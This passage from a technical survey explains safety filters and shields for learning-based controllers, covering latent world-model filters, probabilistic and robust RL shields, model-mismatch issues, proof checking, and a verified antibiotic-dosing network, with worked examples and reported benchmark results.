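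Training has to remove as many violations as possible before each proof attempt. Gradient searches tend to find isolated violations near their starting points. Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees to map whole regions where the conditions probably fail, and draw training examples from those regions. This made certification faster on every benchmark.

At run time, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed action and switches to the backup controller if that state is outside the certified set. On a small physical race car, on a track not used in training, the filtered system never violated the safety constraint. The proof is for a neural network that models the car's motion under the backup controller, so it applies to the real car only if the network matches that motion throughout the certified set.

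### Filters that work from camera images

All these methods need a state and a margin that someone can write down. For a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, the state would have to include the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn the state and the margin from data and call the result a *latent safety filter*.

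The filter has four learned parts. An *encoder* turns the current camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. A *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Together these two form a *world model*. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin l(z). Reinforcement learning then uses the discounted equation to learn V(z) and a safety policy. It trains only on trajectories that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage.

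To check a proposed action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state is above a small positive threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car with three state variables, for which the exact answer can be computed on a grid. They used 250 starting states from which the exact controller stays safe. The image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of them, and a policy trained the same way on the true state avoided it from 246. A perfect policy would have avoided it from all 250, so the failures of both policies come from errors in learning.

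In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one unsafe run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other filtered runs.

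The real robot had to lift an open bag of Skittles. Its world model was learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor controller, using demonstrations with a sealed bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four runs lost a single sweet each. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, probably because the dynamics model's training data had no bags that moved that way.

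In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user define the failure at run time by supplying an image of it. The margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to that image. They calibrate the similarity threshold to recognise a chosen share of failures, but then apply it to the learned V, whose errors the calibration does not cover.

### Filters that let the robot finish its task

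Switching to the safety policy can prevent failures but also keep the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, tested this on the same bag-lifting task, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions. The controller alone succeeded in 38% of the runs and spilled in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of the runs, so the success rate was still 38%.

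The alternative is to use V as a control barrier function and apply the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. This failed at first, with the same 38%, because the classifier's output jumps almost directly from "safe" to "failed", and V therefore jumps too. V is nearly constant over the safe states, so it doesn't indicate which actions are safer until failure is close. The 2025 paper proves that the steepness of V is bounded by a multiple of the steepness of the margin, and adds a penalty on steep slopes when training the margin.

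A second problem is that reinforcement learning trains mostly on the safety policy's actions, whereas the filter has to evaluate the task controller's. Half of the training data therefore comes from a task controller. The filter samples up to 7,600 candidate actions, rates them in about ten milliseconds and picks the closest acceptable one. With both changes, the filter prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

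### When the world model is wrong

A latent filter can only detect failures in advance if its world model predicts them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster. Existing filters meant to detect such errors still let the car crash. One compares the predictions of several networks and acts more conservatively when they disagree, but in the slippery zone the networks agreed on wrong predictions. Another checks whether the learned V is consistent with its training target. V passed this check because V and the target came from the same faulty model.

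At each step, Cao and Bansal measure the error directly by comparing the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V inside that ball. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They then made 480 runs on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying trajectories known to succeed or fail. When the filter received camera images ten steps old, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing method. In simulation, its extra caution left more tasks unfinished. The filter also adapts only after an error has become visible. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails, and assumes that new runs resemble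 the calibration runs.

### Why a certificate on the latent state is not enough

Even a proof of safety for the latent state would not prove that the real system is safe. Suppose that an encoder for the running example keeps only z = |x|. V depends only on |x|, so the value function on z is exact. But x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 both map to z = 0.5. The action u = −0.5 holds the first state where it is and moves the second to −0.6, from which failure is unavoidable. Each state is safe under the right action, but a filter that receives only z cannot determine which action that is.

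*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two margins that a latent certificate needs before it carries over to the real system. One allows for error in the latent dynamics model, and the other for differences in safety between real states that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a filter working from images does not have.

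Mootz and colleagues therefore measure the effect from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the fraction of safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one, which they call the *overlap*. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions if it is to refuse every unsafe one.

The test used a simulated maze in which a ball must avoid a block visible only in the camera image. The overlap was 96% in the latent state of an ordinary world model, because the encoder had discarded the block. A separate encoder, trained only to predict safety, reduced the overlap to 44%. Mootz and colleagues then used a trained classifier as the filter for each latent state, with the threshold set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The filter rejected 30% of safe actions with the world model's latent state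 and 16% with the separate encoder's.

The 2% is an average over all hazards, and it hid the blind spot. The first filter accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the second. A planner steering the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 72% with the second. With the second filter, the share of runs that ended in a collision with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training, instead of using a separate encoder, helped very little.

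## Shields for reinforcement learning

A *shield* is a safety filter for reinforcement learning, usually built from a finite model of the environment and a logical specification. Most of the filters described so far guard a controller that has finished learning, but a shield can also guard an agent while it learns.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. It learns that an action is dangerous by taking it, usually more than once, which is harmless in a simulator but causes accidents on a real machine. Even after training, the agent may still take dangerous actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava in a small grid world, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without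 a shield, the agent learned to get a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

### Winning a game against the environment

*Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed shields for systems such as hardware designs, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the reward and next-state probabilities for each action in each state. They write the safety requirement as a *temporal-logic specification*, a formula that states what must hold and when.

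One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With G for "always" and X for "one second later", the rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

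The synthesis has four steps:

1. Build a finite model of what matters for safety. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The model leaves out the heater.
2. Combine the model with the specification, which adds a memory of how recently the valve moved. The result is a *safety game* with 602 states. Each second, the environment picks any flow within the ranges and the agent picks a valve setting. The agent loses if it ever violates the specification.
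3. Find the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. Start with all states that satisfy the specification, remove every state in which no action is certain to stay among the remaining ones, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each state, allow only the actions that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does.

If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres is too high, because the tank may reach 100. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 is too high. Once the agent opens the valve, it must stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it at 94 litres or more. Once closed, the valve must also stay closed for three seconds, during which outflow can remove 3 litres, so the shield allows the agent to close it only at 4 litres or more.

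This is the backward computation of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability applied to a finite set of states, where it ends with an exact answer. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Both results depend on the model, so neither holds if a leak drains the tank faster than 1 litre per second.

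### Offering a menu or correcting the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a set of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

When the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, the agent learns in a smaller decision process that lacks the unsafe actions. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes therefore also converges with the shield, as long as the agent can observe the shield's memory, such as the time since a valve last moved. Not all implementations support a list of actions that changes from step to step.

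A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. During training, it is hard to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. Penalizing the agent for the action it proposed may not stop it from proposing similar ones. If the agent instead credits the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned, it has no reason to stop. In both cases, the shield must stay on after training.

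Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, note that an agent can also get stuck proposing an unsafe action with a high estimated value if it doesn't learn from rejections. They assign every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value in their setting because rewards are never negative.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones in one step. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

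### How small risks add up

The shields described so far forbid any action that could lead to a violation, even an unlikely one. In an uncertain environment, this may rule out nearly every action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield in a slippery corridor with a pit, where it accepted only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent chose.

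*Probabilistic shields* allow some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) presented an early version. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer computes the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if its risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

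The threshold applies to each action separately and doesn't limit the total. If an agent takes ten actions that each carry an independent risk of 0.5%, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%.

After 100 such actions it is 39%. The risk calculation assumes safe behaviour after the current action, but the shield permits another risky action at the next step.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes data from an environment where the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The shield normally blocked actions with more than a 5% risk of a crash within a chosen number of steps.

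| Steps of look-ahead | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

A longer look-ahead accounts for more of each action's consequences, but the 5% is still not a limit on the whole episode. In an aircraft collision avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe at every look-ahead from 25 to 200 steps.

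### Shields that limit the total risk

Heck and colleagues prove that limiting the total risk always involves a compromise. Suppose that a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability, that each room offers one safe action and one fatal action, and that the specification allows a 50% chance of failure. A robot that takes the fatal action in either room alone meets the specification, but one that takes it in both rooms always fails.

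When the robot picks the fatal action in room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room B. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, a robot could fail with certainty, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a robot that meets the specification. The paper shows that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%, some environment with five states creates this conflict, so no shield of this kind can guarantee the limit in every environment without interfering with some acceptable agent.

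The remedy is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the agent's recorded choices, each with the history that led to it, and adds a choice to its list if even the riskiest behaviour the enlarged list permits stays within the limit. In the example, if it allows the fatal action in room A, it must then refuse it in room B. The order of the records matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

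The shield can also build its list while the agent runs, but it must wait until an episode ends to apply any additions. If it applied them immediately, it would allow the fatal action in whichever room the robot entered, A or B.

The table shows results for agents that seek reward and ignore safety. "Accepted" is the share of the agent's actions that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | Risk without shield | Limit | No-risk shield: accepted | Per-action threshold: risk, accepted | Total-risk shield: risk, accepted |
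|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 5% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 20% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 91.2% | 20% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20%, 74% |

The per-action threshold tended to block either almost every risky action or none. It worked better than the new shield on the larger map, but it isn't guaranteed to. The new shield has to store histories, which took up to about 430 megabytes, but it still made hundreds of decisions per second. A version that ignores history is simpler but can be much stricter. In the smaller drone task with the 20% limit, it accepted only 24% of the actions. These figures don't measure how much reward the agents lost.

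### When the probabilities are unknown

All these risk calculations require the probability of every transition, which a learning agent normally doesn't know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates each probability from samples as an interval rather than a single value. The intervals are wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments).

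Their shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of failure it is still allowed. Along with each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. In the two-room example, the agent starts with 50% and can assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B. This reveals what it intends to do in the other room, the information missing in the impossibility theorem by Heck and colleagues.

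Under the soundness theorem, any policy that obeys the shield stays within the permitted failure probability for all transition probabilities in the intervals, and the agent always has an allowed choice. The theorem assumes that a finite set of states captures everything relevant to safety, and that some behaviour is safe enough even in the worst case. If a true probability lies outside its interval, the guarantee does not apply to the real environment.

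By the optimality theorem, for every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the intervals, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward. The difference disappears if the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risk. The theorem requires bounded rewards and some slack between the lowest achievable risk and the risk limit. If the shield works with a simplified state, each history of simplified states must also correspond to only one real history. A second result compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy in the true environment. In that comparison, the possible loss of reward also depends on the width of the intervals.

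Narrow intervals require many samples. Suppose a model has 10,000 transitions and an action has never caused a failure in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence for the whole model, the failure probability of that action could still be as high as 1.3%. With 20,000 trials, this limit falls to 0.06%. Ruling out a transition requires further knowledge, such as the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

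In experiments with up to 20,000 samples per action and state, the robust shields met the required safety level on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. A shield built from single estimates often failed to meet it with few or moderately many samples. With too few samples, the robust method sometimes could not produce a shield. Each safety figure comes from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to confirm a failure rate of a few percent, so the guarantee depends on the theorem.

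The method samples every action in every state in a simulator before it builds the shield. Brorholt and colleagues instead learn the transition probabilities during training and assume only that they know which transitions are possible. Their shield at first classifies almost every action as unsafe, then allows more as data arrive. Blocking an action also prevents the agent from learning whether it is safe, so at 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This reduces the shield's protection during training.

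### A backup policy and a budget for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the allowed risk among time steps. Their method, RECREG, trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to be as safe as possible. The shield accepts the first policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the amount allowed for that step. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

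The step budgets must add up to no more than the total limit. With a limit of 5% and episodes of 100 steps, each step can have 0.05%. For an endless run the budgets have to shrink, and one suitable choice is

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

With ε = 5%, the first step gets 3% and the hundredth only 0.0003%.

According to the paper's theorem, the total risk stays below ε if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε, but this does not always hold. For example, with a limit of 5% over two steps and a budget of 2.5% for each, the backup policy acts at the first step if every action there carries a risk of 4.9%. The reward-seeking policy may then add almost 2.5% at the second step, which brings the total to about 7%. The total risk is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step budgets, because the backup policy leaves the expected risk unchanged and each accepted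 action raises it by at most its budget. The stated limit is therefore correct when the backup policy's initial risk is zero.

RECREG can use known probabilities, estimate them, or learn the risks directly. With known probabilities the guarantee applies from the first episode. With estimated ones, the number of visits needed for every action in every state grows like

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

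where H is the number of steps within which danger must show up, ε′ is a margin below the step budget, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.1% and 100 states, this is more than ten billion visits, up to a constant factor. When RECREG learns the risks directly, the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

### Continuous states and actions

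A safety game needs a finite list of states. For a continuous plant, a shield can instead use *action projection*. It computes the reachable set for the agent's proposed action and, if that set leaves the safe region, applies the closest action whose reachable set stays inside. The quadratic-program filter for control barrier functions is one example.

In the running example, limit the action to |u| ≤ 0.5 and add a disturbance of up to 0.001 per step. The strongest inward push can stop the state from moving outward as long as 0.1|x| + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the largest safe region is |x| ≤ 0.49. From x = 0.45, the next state lies within 0.001 of 0.495 + 0.1u. It stays in the region for certain if

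0.495 + 0.1u + 0.001 ≤ 0.49, or u ≤ −0.06.

If the agent proposes u = 0.3, the shield applies −0.06.

The calculation treats the action u as an unknown, so a single reachable set covers every possible action. Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes make this possible for larger plants if the action has its own factor. Keeping the set away from obstacles then becomes a constraint on that factor, and an optimiser finds the action that satisfies it and is closest to the one the policy proposed. Any looseness in the over-approximation makes the shield stricter than necessary.

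Projection also affects learning. In the example, every proposal above −0.06 leads to the same action and reward, so the agent can't learn from the rewards which of these proposals is better.

A shield can also adapt to a plant that it knows only roughly, if the safety proof contains the unknown quantity as a parameter. Suppose that the growth factor in the running example is some number a instead of 1.1, that a is at most ā, and that there is no disturbance. A safe action then exists everywhere in the region

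|x| ≤ 0.05/(ā − 1).

This proof covers every ā above 1.05. If the initial upper bound on a is 1.2, the shield keeps the agent within 0.25 of zero. Once measurements lower the bound to 1.12, the shield lets the agent move up to 0.42 from zero, without a new proof. If the bound on a holds with 99% confidence, so does the safety guarantee. Heck and colleagues mention a programming-language framework among recent methods that adapt the safety model to observed data.

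### The price in reward

Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all four test domains, and often learned faster. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and collected more reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

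In the grid worlds and the driving task, a violation also brought a penalty, so the shield removed actions that a good agent would have avoided anyway. Goodall and Belardinelli also used Seaquest, where one of their safety rules closely matches good play, and even their unshielded agent rarely broke that rule.

The result is different when riskier behaviour earns more reward. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where it may slip, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 9.57, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield with a look-ahead of up to 75 steps had no effect. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell to 5.12.

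On the gravity-well task, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35 but was almost always unsafe. A shield given the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. A shield that had to estimate the probabilities reduced it to 8.27, with about the same share of unsafe episodes, so much of the lost reward came from having to estimate them.

Updating the shield frequently can also hurt, because each update changes the environment in which the agent is learning. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, updating the shield every 1,000 episodes gave a reward of 5.27, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Updating it every 250 episodes gave a reward of −10.74, and 9.7% of episodes were unsafe.

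A shield can permit the best safe policy and still make that policy hard to learn. With ProbShield, as with the robust shield, the agent divides a risk budget among the possible next states, which in theory preserves the optimal reward. Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with RECREG, giving both the true probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward, safety | ProbShield: reward, safety |
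|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Colour-bomb grid | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

RECREG earned higher rewards than ProbShield in all four tasks, although RECREG's measured safety on media streaming was slightly below the requirement. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower rewards to its larger action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

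## Where the mathematical model and the real system differ

A proof applies to a set of equations that the real machine follows only approximately. In the Single Pendulum benchmark from ARCH-COMP 2026, a small change in the equations can reverse the verification result. A small ReLU network applies a torque to an inverted pendulum every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving outward at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radians.

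CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each prove in about four seconds or less that the system meets the specification if the motor holds each torque until the next reading. But Sasaki and colleagues report that under immrax's assumption of continuous feedback, a simulated pendulum starting from the upper corner of the initial set is still outside the permitted range after half a second. Akinwande and colleagues found that the specification also fails under Euler's method, which uses the rate of change at the start of each interval for the whole interval.

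These verdicts are consistent because they are about three different systems. The running example, an Euler approximation of the plant ẋ = x + u, shows the same pattern. The table compares the three models under the controller u = −2x.

| Model | Factor per 0.1 s | State after 1 s, starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action held, exact motion | 0.895 | 0.329 |
| Action held, Euler steps | 0.900 | 0.349 |
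| Continuous feedback | 0.905 | 0.368 |

A specification that requires |x| ≤ 0.34 after one second holds only in the first model. Holding the action speeds up convergence here because the controller keeps applying the push it chose at the start of the interval, when the state was farther from zero.

Long Euler steps can distort the motion much more. In the TORA benchmark, a cart on a spring has to reach a goal set within five seconds, and the controller acts every half second. Without the arm that steadies it, the cart would swing with constant amplitude. Euler's method would multiply that amplitude by √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.12, at each step, tripling it in ten steps. Both TORA reach specifications hold in the continuous-time competition, but Akinwande and colleagues mark them as false for the Euler version.

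The remedy is to model the machine's actual timing and enclose the motion between samples, as Taylor models do. If the delay between reading and action varies, the proof must also cover the whole range of delays.

### Errors in the equations of motion

Even if the model's timing is right, its values for the mass, friction or motor strength may be slightly wrong. The usual remedy is to count the model's error as part of the disturbance w. The proof then covers every plant whose next state differs from the model's prediction by no more than the bound on w.

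In the running example, the set |x| ≤ 1 remains invariant under disturbances of up to 0.1. If the true growth factor is 1.17 instead of 1.1, the prediction is off by at most 0.07 inside the set, so the proof still applies, but only 0.03 of the disturbance bound remains for wind and other outside forces. With a growth factor of 1.25, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.05x, and the state leaves the set.

For a model learned from data, one can measure the error at many states, but the proof needs a bound on the error at every state. Suppose the measured error is at most 0.02, every state lies within 0.01 of a measured one, and the error changes by at most 3 per unit of distance between states. The error is then at most 0.02 + 3 · 0.01 = 0.05 everywhere. The limit of 3 has to come from knowledge of the plant, because no finite number of measurements can rule out a sharper change between them. The proofs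 by Zhou and colleagues for vehicle platoons depend on an assumption of this kind.

The bound also holds only in the region where the measurements were made. A reachability proof must therefore show that the computed sets stay inside this region, since the learned model may be badly wrong outside it.

### Controllers that work from camera images

For a controller that reads images, the largest gap is usually in the model of the camera. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the loop as

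x⁺ = D(x, C(P(x, e))).

Here P is the camera, C the controller, D the plant, and e everything else that affects the picture, such as the weather or the colour of the car ahead. Nobody can write down P mathematically. A requirement such as "the controller recognises every image of a car five metres ahead" has no precise meaning, because the set of all such images has no definition.

If a separate component first estimates the state from the image, the proof can leave the image out. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the estimation error as a second adversary alongside the disturbance, and computes whether the system stays safe under the worst combination of the two. In the running example, a controller that reads x + e instead of x gives

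x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.2(x + e) = 0.9x − 0.2e.

The set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant if |e| ≤ 0.5. The hard part is then showing that this bound on e holds for every image the camera can deliver, including those with glare or a dirty lens. Tests on recorded images can provide only statistical evidence for it.

Many networks map pixels directly to actions, so they produce no state estimate whose error could be bounded. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a trained image generator, which produces an image from the state and some *latent variables*, extra numbers that represent the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with only a few inputs, so the usual tools can analyse it over all states and all permitted latent values.

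The first version of this method gave very loose results. It divided the states into cells, bounded the action over each cell, and bounded the next state separately, which lost the correlation between state and action. It also rounded each reachable set outward to whole cells. Cai and colleagues include the plant in the network and unroll several steps into a single graph. On a model of an aircraft steering along a taxiway, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system whose generator has 24 times as many image outputs, only the new method could prove any states safe.

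Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Even with imperfect generated images, the proof holds for the real system if, in every state, each action the controller takes on a real image is also one it takes on some generated image. Developers can test this condition on recorded images but can't prove it for images that nobody has taken.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. This avoids artificial variation that enlarges the reachable set, but the proof covers only one appearance of each scene. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the latent variables and bounds the images over their whole range. To keep the bounds tight enough, it splits the initial set into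 cells and combines forward and backward analysis with a search for failures.

### Errors in the verifier

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its code has a bug. Yang and colleagues found such an error in a six-variable aircraft certificate. Verifiers usually analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the device rounds after every operation, so a property that holds with almost no margin may fail on the device.

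One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no state between 0 and 1 in the running example leads to x⁺ > 1. On this interval x⁺ = 0.9x, so the solver only has to supply the multiplier 0.9. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.9 gives x⁺ ≤ 0.9, which contradicts x⁺ > 1. For a larger ReLU network, the proof is a tree of neuron splits with a list of such multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker only has to multiply and add, even if the solver searched for hours to find the proof.

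In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe a checker of this kind that is formally verified and can import proofs from the network verifier Marabou. They plan to connect it to their own tool, which for now accepts the verifier's answer without checking it.

### Joining the network's proof to the system's proof

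That tool, *Vehicle*, addresses another possible error. A network verifier can prove a property of the network, and an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks human-written proofs line by line, can prove that this property makes the whole system safe. If somebody copies the property from one tool to the other by hand, the two versions may differ. For example, one may use metres and the other the rescaled numbers that the network receives.

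With Vehicle, the developer writes the property once, and the tool translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for the theorem prover. The prover can then prove that any function with this property keeps the system safe, so the proof requires no other facts about the network.

Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a car in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind speed w changes by some d between −1 and 1, and the car moves sideways:

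p⁺ = p + v + w⁺.

Here p is the distance from the centre of the road and v the sideways velocity from steering. The sensor reads s = p + e with an error e of at most 0.25, and the network N changes the velocity by N(s⁺, s). The required property is

|N(s⁺, s) + 2s⁺ − s| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

In other words, the network's output is s − 2s⁺ + r, where |r| is below 1.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion, we find that the positions cancel:

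p⁺ + v⁺ + w⁺ = e − 2e⁺ + r.

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2. The next position equals the right-hand side plus one more change in the wind, so it is less than 3 from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the network's property applies again, and the same argument holds at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four theorem provers, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

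The network's property enters these proofs as an axiom or an assumption. The theorem prover checks everything that follows from it, but trust in the property itself depends on Marabou and Vehicle being correct.

### What the dosing proof establishes

Vancomycert, the antibiotic controller by Sirman and colleagues, applies the same method to a continuous plant. In its model, a dose D raises the concentration in the blood after t units of time by

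C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The constants kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume in which it spreads. The curve rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The specification that Daggitt and colleagues export for this case uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a toxic limit of 30. Each dose then peaks after about 0.25 time units and adds 0.0415·D at its peak. The network's property becomes

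c + 0.0415 · dose ≤ 30,

where c is the concentration when the dose is due. At c = 20, for example, the largest permitted dose is about 241.

The safety proof in Rocq is an induction over the doses. Doses are at least 2 time units apart, so all earlier ones have passed their peaks and their combined concentration can only fall from its current value, c. The new dose adds at most 30 − c, so the total stays at or below 30 until the next decision, when the same argument applies. The exact peak involves irrational numbers, which Marabou cannot handle. The developers replace each with a slightly lower and a slightly higher fraction, and Rocq proves that the true value lies in between.

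Marabou checks the network for every age from 18 to 89, every weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and ranges of temperature and white blood cell count. It cannot handle strict inequalities, so when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network is required to output less than 0.001, which the system treats as no dose. The theorem applies only if the software around the network also treats these outputs as no dose.

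The proof assumes that the exact concentration is known at each decision and that the values of kₐ, kₑ and V are correct. The Rocq theorem holds for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network for one set of constants at a time. If V is really 8 instead of 10, the permitted dose of 241 adds 12.5 instead of 10, and the concentration reaches 32.5. Such errors are realistic because V varies between patients. Sirman and colleagues adjust V for age and weight in the simulation that produced the training data, but use a fixed value in the verified property to keep the property linear.

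The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors treat severe bloodstream infections with infusions. A similar argument should work for infusions, but it would need a different concentration curve and a new proof.

The theorem also leaves out the drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The first dose depends on this initial concentration, but the theorem adds up only the doses that the controller gives. The argument extends to the drug already in the blood if its concentration is falling.

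Finally, the theorem rules out overdoses but does not show that the treatment works. A network that gives almost no antibiotic would also satisfy the theorem. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network chose doses, because they trained it only to demonstrate the method.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions can fail after deployment, such as when a motor wears out or a patient's kidney function declines. *Run-time assurance* can handle such failures with a safety filter's monitor and backup controller. The best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, uses a simple, verified controller as the backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s.

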